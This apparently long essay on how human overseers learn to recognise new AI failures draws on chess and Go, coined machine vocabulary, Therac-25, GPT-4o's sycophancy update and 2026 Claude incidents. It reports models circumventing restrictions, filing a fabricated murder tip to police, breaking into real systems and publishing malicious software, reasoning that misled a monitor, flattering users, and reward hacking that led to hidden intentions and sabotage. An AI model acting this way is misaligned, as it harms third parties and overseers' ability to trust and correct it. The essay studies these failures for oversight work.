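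This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn from a machine something they would almost never find alone. But people already have the concept of losing a little now to gain more later, and use it when they pay for a training course. The participants' difficulty was closer to that of the people who knew the story of the general and the fortress but didn't think to apply it to the tumour.

Players could also see the scores, so they knew whom to copy. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of players in the mixed populations chose a machine. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who copied somebody at random instead of the best performer, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared.

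### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

Seeing such moves doesn't seem to have been enough for other professionals to learn from them. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million professional moves and found that players began to play more like AI only once they could observe its reasoning. That became possible in late 2017 with Leela Zero, a free program that people could run themselves to see which continuations it considered. Players without access did not improve, but according to the review *Computers and chess masters*,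 these were Korean players serving in the army. Military service may have reduced their practice in other ways, so they are an imperfect control group.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that seeing the reasoning made the difference. A free program also lets a player check thousands of her own moves, so she could improve from the amount of feedback without following any of the program's reasoning. The timing of the releases can't show which explanation is right, because players got the reasoning and the feedback at the same time.

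*Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions rose modestly, by about two percentage points in under two years, and then levelled off. Younger players improved more. The same review reports that Minkyu Shin and colleagues returned to the subject in 2023 and found that better decisions went together with more novel moves, so people weren't only memorising the program's games.

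The change looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Players had experimented far more in the early 1930s. The main measure covers only the first two moves of a game, so players may well have learned more about the middle game. Beheim suggests that human and machine play had largely converged.

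If so, Go may be an unusually easy case, because people had studied it for well over a thousand years before there were strong Go programs and had already found many of the good ideas. People have studied AI agents for far less time. Even in Go, learning from the programs has not brought people close to their level. No human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185.

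### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they were learning, and the researchers could describe it only roughly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, see this as a general problem. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words (neologisms) for machine concepts. A word is shorter than a description and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

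A new word may also keep people from assuming too much. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label the neuron's concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. "Deceptive" might benefit from a similar label when an overseer applies it to an agent, because the ordinary word implies human motives.

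Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts we lack, in response to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They also reject the objection that longer descriptions in existing words are enough. They grant that such descriptions may be possible but think them too cumbersome to reason with. They accept that naming a concept doesn't make anyone understand it, and that the learner has to be capable of understanding it.

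*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of adding such words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers added a new word and gave it the embedding of an existing word unrelated to its intended meaning. They then added a request containing the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", to 700 questions, and trained the model to favour answers with a particular feature over its usual ones. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

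They trained words for seven features, including flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. People already understand flattery and short answers, so the experiment taught a model human concepts, which is a different task from teaching people a machine's concept. A further experiment came somewhat closer to a machine concept, with a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers gave it five examples instead.

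### A "lack" answer

The researchers also asked Gemma what the new words meant. It gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. It also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect a model much as the new word does, but to people the two words seem unrelated.

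Some of these synonyms may come from the embedding a word started with in training. The word for flattering answers started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". Yet asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed a quarter of the gap in flattery.

Longer explanations were often easier to understand, and closed 83% of the gap on average when the researchers used them in place of the new words. But an explanation can have the right effect and still be misleading about what the word does. For the word that produced wrong answers, the explanation told the model to avoid complete sentences and sometimes to write random characters. It closed 127% of the gap, so it worked even better than the training examples, but a model that writes random characters will give wrong answers whatever the new word meant.

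*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B Instruct. The new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, but a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction closed 85.7% and the new word only 69.2%. Existing vocabulary therefore seems adequate for ideas people already have. When the researchers asked the model about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced made-up terms, such as "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, so an overseer can't assume that every strange term stands for a machine concept.

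All these tests measured how words affect models. Researchers could test whether a neologism helps people by showing them answers produced with and without it, then asking them to sort new answers the same way. If people can't do this, the word lets them control the model but doesn't help them understand it.

### From good moves to acceptable acts

An overseer would usually have to learn under worse conditions than the chess players did. Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players because they thought only people at the frontier of chess knowledge were likely to be ready for AlphaZero's ideas. Brinkmann's participants needed no such talent, but the strategy they learned can be stated in one sentence. Nobody knows which kind of lesson an unfamiliar agent would require, or who the top experts on agent behaviour are.

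The games also had a true score, which let Go players judge whether a program was worth learning from and justified grading the grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves. An analyst reading a log has no such score. She lacks the feedback that makes intuition trustworthy, and she may not know whose judgment to copy. In Brinkmann's simulation, the benefit disappeared when learners didn't know whom to copy.

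The filters are also a problem for overseeing AI. Schut and colleagues could discard any concept that they couldn't teach to another network, since a chess player loses little by never hearing of it. But a concept that leads an agent to do harm matters even if nobody can learn it.

If researchers did extract the concept that led the sales agent to the public cache, and the analyst learned it from a few dozen logs, she could predict when an agent would look for another route after a refusal. That would be a real advance, but she would still have to decide whether the agent should look for one. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice surprised experts, but they didn't have to decide whether it was allowed, because the rules of chess already determined that.

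An overseer trained the way the grandmasters were could even become a worse judge of an AI. The grandmasters scored higher the more they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable when AlphaZero is the better player. If a company scored its overseers on how well they predicted an agent's next step, a high score would show that they understood the agent. But scoring them on whether they approved of the agent's steps would give the highest scores to overseers who never stopped it.

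## How long has it taken people to recognise new kinds of machine failure?

Unlike the grandmasters, who knew they could learn something from AlphaZero's games, an overseer usually has to discover first that there is anything to learn. Past failures show how long this took, and whether people were slow to see what had happened, to work out what kind of failure it was, or to respond.

Four moments in such a history can be dated:

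1. the first instance, when a machine first fails in this way;
2. the first notice, when someone realises that something is wrong, even if they can't say what;
3. the first correct description, when someone says what kind of failure it is well enough to predict when it will happen again;
4. the first usable test, when people can check a machine for the fault without waiting for it to do harm.

If people take a long time to notice an event, they have failed to see it. If they notice it soon but take a long time to describe it, the failure is in classifying it. They can fail to act at any point, because people can often stop a machine before they understand it.

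The table gives the dates of these moments for a radiation machine that burned patients, a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users, and an AI model that sent the police a false tip about a murder.

| | Therac-25 | GPT-4o update | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | 3 June 1985 | In testing; public from 24 April 2025 | 18 July 2026 |
| First notice | Same day, by the patient | Before release, by testers | 28 September 2026 |
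| First correct description | April 1986 | 27 April 2025 | By 9 October 2026 |
| First usable test | April 1986, for one of the faults | Published by researchers from 2022, but not among the release checks until after the incident | None confirmed by 9 October 2026 |
| From first (public) instance to description | About ten months | Three days | At most 83 days |

### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 treated cancer either with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times as much current, because a filter absorbed much of the X-ray beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the stronger electron beam without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied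 largely on software to prevent this, whereas earlier machines had separate mechanical and electrical safeguards.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed six overdoses from lawsuits and government records. The first patient, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. Her doctor at first attributed the reddening of her skin to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. Later that month, the hospital's physicist asked AECL, the manufacturer, whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later its engineers told him that it couldn't. The Therac-20, an older model, had circuits that checked for this problem.

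Over the following months, people found a different explanation for each new burn:

- In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude, though it admitted that it couldn't be sure of the cause.
- In Yakima, Washington, in December 1985, a patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they didn't. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff settled on "cause unknown".
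- In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, a patient felt something like an electric shock. Engineers followed that misleading analogy and looked for an electrical fault. They found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April.

Four days later, the same operator in Tyler treated another patient, and the screen again showed "Malfunction 54". The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through her keystrokes with her. She had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. Hager found that the fault appeared only when someone made this correction quickly. The software took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets, and it checked for edits only while setting the first one. A fast correction could put the turntable in the electron position but leave the beam at X-ray strength.

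With practice, Hager could produce the fault whenever he liked, so he had a correct description of it and a usable test for it at almost the same time. AECL also reproduced it within two days of the accident and measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses.

Although the burns were visible, operators couldn't tell from the display that patients had received an overdose. The display in Hamilton read "no dose", and the one in Tyler showed 6 units out of the 202 requested, because the detectors couldn't measure such a strong beam. Operators had also grown used to error messages. At one clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

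Classification took much longer. In *Medical Devices*, a later account, Leveson points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out software errors and that investigators then looked only at the hardware. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Suppose an engineer took that number as his prior, then saw evidence a million times more likely if the computer was at fault than if it wasn't. He would still put the chance of a computer fault at only about 0.4%, so burns to a few patients would probably not have convinced him.

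AECL could have acted without knowing the cause. In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position. In November the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, instead of letting the operator continue by pressing one key. AECL had done neither by the following March, when the operator in Tyler pressed that key and gave her patient a second dose as he was getting up to find help.

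Even Hager's description was too narrow. AECL had told hospitals to disable the cursor key, but on 17 January 1987 the machine in Yakima overdosed another patient because of a different software fault. A counter regularly returned to zero, which made the program skip a safety check. Leveson and Turner argue that the basic mistake was to build a machine that depended on software for its safety, and that fixing individual bugs could not make it safe.

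The date of the first instance also depends on how broadly someone describes the failure. New students at the University of Chicago had been blowing fuses on a Therac-20 for as long as the centre had owned the machine, but its physicist traced the problem to the same editing fault only after the Tyler accidents. The older machine's safeguards had reduced a potentially fatal error to a nuisance, so nobody had much reason to classify it.

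### A chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that people recognised much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

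Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. They had noticed something but had not classified it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to go with these results over the testers' unease and released the update.

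OpenAI already had the concept of sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and researchers had been publishing tests for it since 2022. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked it. The trial with users was a poor substitute because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal, so the trial partly checked the model against the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

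The main failures here were in classifying the problem and then in acting on it. OpenAI now thinks it should have given the testers' impressions more weight, but it doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every bad update and half of the good ones, their unease only doubles the odds that an update is bad. That might justify another week of testing, but it is a weak reason to cancel a release.

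OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. The programmer Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second account, published on 2 May. Anyone who relied on the first account alone would have thought that nobody noticed the problem until after the release.

### A witness who saw nothing

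Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. The company considers the outside impact minimal.

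One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. An automated test had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

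The model sent the tip to the police on 18 July 2026. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

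Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days, and Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police. The 81-day delay therefore came almost entirely from not noticing the tip. Someone had to read the log to find the invented witness statement, but they didn't need a new concept to know that inventing one in a murder case is wrong.

It is less clear what kind of failure the false tip was. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the models that got around a fee and the sales agent at the public cache, but it fits the false tip badly, because nothing had blocked the model from doing its task. Perhaps the tip belongs with cases in which a model treats the real world as an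 exercise, but one example can't settle that.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It could have banned form submissions on real websites before the test began, since it didn't need a theory of why a model would fill in a form to foresee that the form might reach a real person.

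### An explanation that lasted six weeks

A first description can also be wrong, as Anthropic found with a more serious set of incidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

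On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Researchers had rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

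The log had contained the models' own misleading explanation from the start. Reading it more carefully might have raised doubts, but the researchers needed experiments to test them. An automated monitor they tried on the Mythos 5 incident would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic doesn't regard either problem as a new kind of failure, since it had described milder forms of both in earlier reports. Its audits before release still didn't reveal that a model would go this far. It had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic had the concept but didn't know where to look for the next example. In August the company announced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person (Anthropic's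 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). That is a usable test for break-outs, but it doesn't cover cases like the false tip, which came from a model that was supposed to have web access.

### A result that surprised the experts

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described a failure that had no name, and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a coding assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

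The researchers came across this while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Foreseeing the effect would have been harder still, because the people in the survey only had to rate a possibility that someone else had written down. But their surprise doesn't show that they would have been slow to recognise the behaviour, since anyone who reads praise for Hitler knows at once that something has gone wrong. The difficulty was in thinking to ask the model questions unrelated to code, because a developer who trains a model on bad code will naturally check its code. Earlier models may therefore have had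 the same fault without anyone seeing it, so nobody can date the first instance.

Once the concept existed, researchers could look for other examples. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports one from November 2025. Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat for high scores on real coding tasks also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do those things. The concept helped people find this new case within nine months, so it has passed part of the test of predicting consequences.

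### What a machine can do in the meantime

The number of people a failure can reach before anyone describes it is roughly

people reached = people per day × days of delay

The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years. If all eleven machines were equally busy, together they took on about 2,350 new patients in the 312 days from the first overdose on any of them to the second in Tyler. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. Each used it on at least one day of the week, so it averaged at least 71 million users a day. At that rate, it reached 2,350 people in about three seconds.

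Not all of those users got a sycophantic answer, and most flattery does little harm compared with a radiation burn. But a company can recognise a fault a hundred times faster than AECL did and still expose far more people to it.

The speed at which a single case causes harm also varies widely. Simulations of the first Tyler accident suggest that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, so no overseer could have interrupted the dose. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In that time, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then entered a security company's database using credentials that one of those systems had leaked. A person watching would have had hours to stop it. But Anthropic didn't find a fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August. In seven months, a single copy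 of a model could complete about 150 consecutive 34-hour runs.

### When people were quick

The sycophancy case is the best evidence that people can recognise a failure quickly and correctly. Within three days of the release, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called the model's personality "too sycophant-y". Late that Sunday, staff changed the standing instructions given to ChatGPT in every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Their task was easier because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations, a huge number of people were having them, a word for it already existed, and the previous model was ready to use again.

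Hager was just as quick once he had two accidents to compare. The first had suggested an electric shock. The second involved the same operator, error message and correction on the screen, which made the pattern much easier to see. Few-shot learning is of little use unless someone compares the examples, and AECL had not done so. It had reports from several hospitals by then and should have been in a better position than Hager, but it had explained each injury separately and told hospitals that there were no others.

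Some people were on the right track even earlier. The first patient knew immediately what had happened to her, and the physicist in Marietta asked nearly the right question within weeks. OpenAI's testers were uneasy before anyone outside the company had used the update. In each case, someone with more authority or more data overruled them. We should be careful with this pattern, though, because people remember the hunches that came true. Other hunches were wrong, such as the Yakima staff's suspicion of a heating pad.

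### Failures missing from the record

All these delays come from failures that somebody eventually recognised, so they make recognition look faster than it is. Suppose 100 new kinds of failure begin on the same day, and people recognise half of them after one month and the other half after three years. A historian who makes a list at the end of the first year will find 50 failures with an average delay of one month, although the average for all 100 is 18.5 months.

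A list of the Claude break-ins made on 31 July 2026 would have had only three entries, because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident from January. Anthropic noticed the omission only while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Similarly, the staff in Yakima reopened their "cause unknown" case only after the machine injured a second patient there. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the US regulator heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

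Famous cases are also biased in the other direction. Among the failures people do catch, they overrepresent slow recognition, because people probably won't publish a report about a fault they found and fixed within a day or so. We can't estimate a typical delay from three cases, and we don't know how many other failures people recognised quickly.

Searching old logs can uncover some failures that people missed. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as severe as the four it already knew about. This is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic could only search for a kind of failure that someone had already described, and the search didn't rule out milder ones. Anthropic found the false police tip 19 days after publishing the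 result.

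## What makes quick judgments of new cases more reliable?

Fritz Hager found the Therac-25's editing fault after a second accident, which he could compare with the first. Overseers shouldn't have to wait for a second accident and can instead compare cases routinely. They can also label cases more usefully, reassess early verdicts, wait when unsure, get help from an AI, or replace some judgments with mechanical checks.

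### Comparing two cases

In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner and colleagues gave 124 management consultants two accounts of negotiations that ended in a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. For example, two companies that disagree about next year's sales can agree on a price that varies with those sales. Half the consultants wrote down the parallels between the accounts, while the others analysed one account at a time. They all then tried to think of another example of the principle, preferably from their own experience. Of those who had compared the accounts, 70% found one, against 47% of the others. The consultants also negotiated in pairs, and 59% of the pairs who had compared the accounts agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs.

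Some consultants may have invented their examples, so a later experiment tested whether 73 students recalled stories they had read half an hour earlier. Comparing two new cases raised the share who recalled the matching story from 6% to 27%. It also reduced the share who recalled a story with only surface similarities from 78% to 30%.

One explanation comes from MAC/FAC, the computer model of memory from section 3. In the version used here, every content vector has the same length, so each element counts for more in a case that has fewer of them. Suppose the cache log has ten equally weighted elements. Eight are surface details, such as a server and a file. The other two are relations: a refusal led to a search for another route, and the search succeeded. The librarian's errand also has ten elements but shares only the two relations, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2. The faulty update that locked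 everyone out shares five surface details and scores 5/10, or 0.5, so it comes to mind first. If the analyst compares the log with a case that has the same structure but different details, she may keep only the two relations. The librarian's errand then scores 2/√20, or about 0.45, and the faulty update scores 0 because it shares neither relation.

Comparison also raised the share of students who solved the tumour problem from 5% to 31%. But only the students who compared problems got a hint that one strategy would solve both, which may explain part of the gain.

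Comparing cases has helped several groups of negotiators. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) found in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* that business students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as those who received the same cases separately. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), the same researchers found that teams that studied the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. Giving advice on each case was also a poor substitute for comparison. Thompson, Loewenstein and Gentner report in *Avoiding missed opportunities in managerial life* that the quality of students' advice did not predict how they later negotiated. An analyst who writes a sensible comment on every incident may therefore learn less than one who has to say what two incidents have in common.

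People rarely make such comparisons unprompted. Of the consultants who analysed the accounts separately, only 17% mentioned a link between them, although the accounts were on consecutive pages. An incident form could ask for a comparison, but somebody would still have to choose the second case. The researchers knew which principle they wanted to teach and picked cases that shared it. An analyst who picks from memory will probably choose another break-in, and the comparison will then strengthen her first impression.

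A company could instead keep a small file of varied incidents, including some in which the agent did nothing wrong, and have her sort the new incident among them. In *Sorting out the problem of inert knowledge* (2020), sorting cases into categories worked better than comparing two cases.

### Names that describe what happened

The words in an incident file also affect what people can recall. Jamrozik and Gentner (2020), in *Relational labeling unlocks inert knowledge*, studied terms such as "positive feedback loop", which applies both to a microphone too close to its speaker and to melting ice that speeds up global warming. They had 251 people read a set of passages and then, 15 minutes later, a second set. Each of ten passages in the second set shared its structure with one earlier passage and its subject with another. Participants wrote down which earlier passages the new ones reminded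 them of.

Without labels, people recalled an average of 1.6 of the ten structural matches and 4.6 of the matches in subject. When only the earlier passages had labels for their structure, people recalled 3.2 to 3.4 structural matches. Labelling only the new passages raised the average from 1.6 to 2.5 if the label came before the passage, but made no reliable difference if it came after. People did best when both sets had labels, though they may only have matched the words in the labels.

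In a second experiment, with 114 people, labeling only the new passages worked about as well as labeling only the old ones. Subject labels, such as "anatomy", did not reliably help people recall passages on the same subject, probably because people notice the subject without a label.

This suggests filing the sales agent's step under "found another route after a refusal" instead of "cache incident". The longer name could remind people of the episode when an agent asks a second agent to open a file, even though no cache is involved. Unlike "intrusion", it also doesn't imply that the step was wrong.

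The researchers knew the correct structure of every passage, but the analyst has to guess which relation matters. If she files the episode under "concealed its route" when the agent had named its source, everyone who searches the file will find the episode among the wrong cases.

### Grade, revise, regrade

Criteria drift is less of a problem if people expect their criteria to change and plan for it. The analyst could proceed as follows:

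1. She takes a random sample of logs and records a verdict and a short reason for each.
2. She writes criteria that explain her verdicts, and a colleague applies them to the same logs without seeing what she decided.
3. They discuss the disagreements, revise the criteria and write down the reason for every change, which will help them tell learning from giving in.
4. She regrades the whole sample without looking at her old verdicts.
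5. Both of them try the criteria on fresh logs, and start again if those logs require another change.

Skipping the fourth step can make an agent's behavior seem to have changed when only the grading has. Suppose the analyst reads 100 logs from an old version of the agent and then 100 from a new one. In each set, 20 agents used a public copy after a refusal. She counts the first 20 as intrusions, then decides that public copies are acceptable if nobody meant to withhold the contents, and clears the second 20. She will report that the new version has eliminated these intrusions, although the agents behaved identically. Regrading the first 100 logs would correct this. It will probably change some labels, since the annotators who relabelled dialogues after a few weeks kept only about two thirds of their original labels.

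The sample also has to contain the behaviour that would change her mind. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of logs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n logs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 20 logs has a 64% chance of including a behaviour found in 5% of logs. For a 95% chance, she would need 59 logs, or 299 if the behaviour is found in only 1% of them. No practical sample will prepare her for something that agents have never done, so she also needs a rule for cases that the criteria don't cover.

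### When a pause is worth its price

One such rule is to treat anything that fits no existing category as not yet permitted. The agent waits, or works on another part of the task, until someone has learned more about the case.

Waiting has a cost, so it shouldn't be automatic. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of that harm, q the chance that a review would catch it, and D the cost of the delay. Suppose that harmless actions go ahead after the review. Letting the agent continue then has an expected cost of pH, while pausing costs D + p(1 − q)H. Pausing is cheaper if

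p × q × H > D

Suppose the sales agent is about to email its report to a supplier. The analyst estimates a 2% chance that the figures are confidential, in which case the leak would cost the company $50,000. A call to the owner would reveal that they are confidential 80% of the time, but sending the report late would cost $100. Pausing to call prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800, well above the $100 cost of the delay.

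Her estimate of 2% is little more than a guess, since the action has no precedent, but she doesn't need to rely on it. The two sides are equal when p, the chance of a leak, is 100 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.25%. She only has to decide whether the chance is above one in 400, which is easier than deciding what kind of act she is looking at.

The answer can change if the action is reversible. Suppose the agent instead saves the report in a shared folder, and withdrawing it before the supplier downloads it would limit the loss to $500. If nobody notices the problem by then, the loss is still $50,000.

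| What the agent does | Expected loss a pause prevents | Cost of the pause | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the report; a reviewer would check carefully | $800 | $100 | Pause |
| Emails the report; a reviewer would catch only 5% of leaks | $50 | $100 | Continue |
| Saves it; someone is certain to notice a problem in time | $8 | $100 | Continue |
| Saves it; there is a 50% chance that someone notices in time | $404 | $100 | Pause |

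With these figures, letting the agent continue is better only if the chance that someone notices a mistake in time is above about 88%. Being able to undo an action therefore helps little unless someone notices that it needs undoing. For example, the police could have deleted Claude's false murder tip at any time, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it for 72 days.

The second row of the table shows the risk of pausing too often. If the agent stops at every unfamiliar step, the analyst will start approving requests without reading them, and q will fall until the pauses cause greater losses than they prevent. The company would then have to reserve pauses for actions that could do serious or lasting damage.

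A pause also needs a deadline and a named person who will decide. Without them, the pause becomes permanent and nobody learns whether the practice was safe. Sometimes stopping is more dangerous than continuing, as when an agent has moved half the records from one database to another. The agent's owners have to work out a safe stopping point before it starts.

### Combining human and AI raters

AI can also help with the review itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested two ways of doing this. In hybridization, an AI and a person judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use in each case. In rater assistance, the person sees some of the AI's output before judging.

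An AI rater that searched the web and a group of online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Using the workers' answers for those sentences gave about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

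The effect of the AI's help depended on what it showed the workers. When it showed its reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided workers where the verdict was right but worse where it was wrong. When it showed only search results and quotations from web pages, workers were right 79.3% of the time where its hidden verdict was correct, up from 71.3%, and did no worse where it was wrong. Sending the uncertain sentences to workers with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

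In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the earlier gain, because people who had taken part before could join the final test of evidence.

Combining judgments worked less well on more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. An overseer would have the same difficulty with a new kind of failure if the AI were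 confidently wrong about it.

### Who should extend human concepts?

Jain and colleagues argue that even if AI becomes better than people at fact-checking, which has right answers at least in principle, people will still be needed for questions of value. This is because human values keep changing, and people are right by definition about what they prefer. An AI might predict well what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but the researchers think it unlikely to work this out in completely new ones unless someone asks people what they want.

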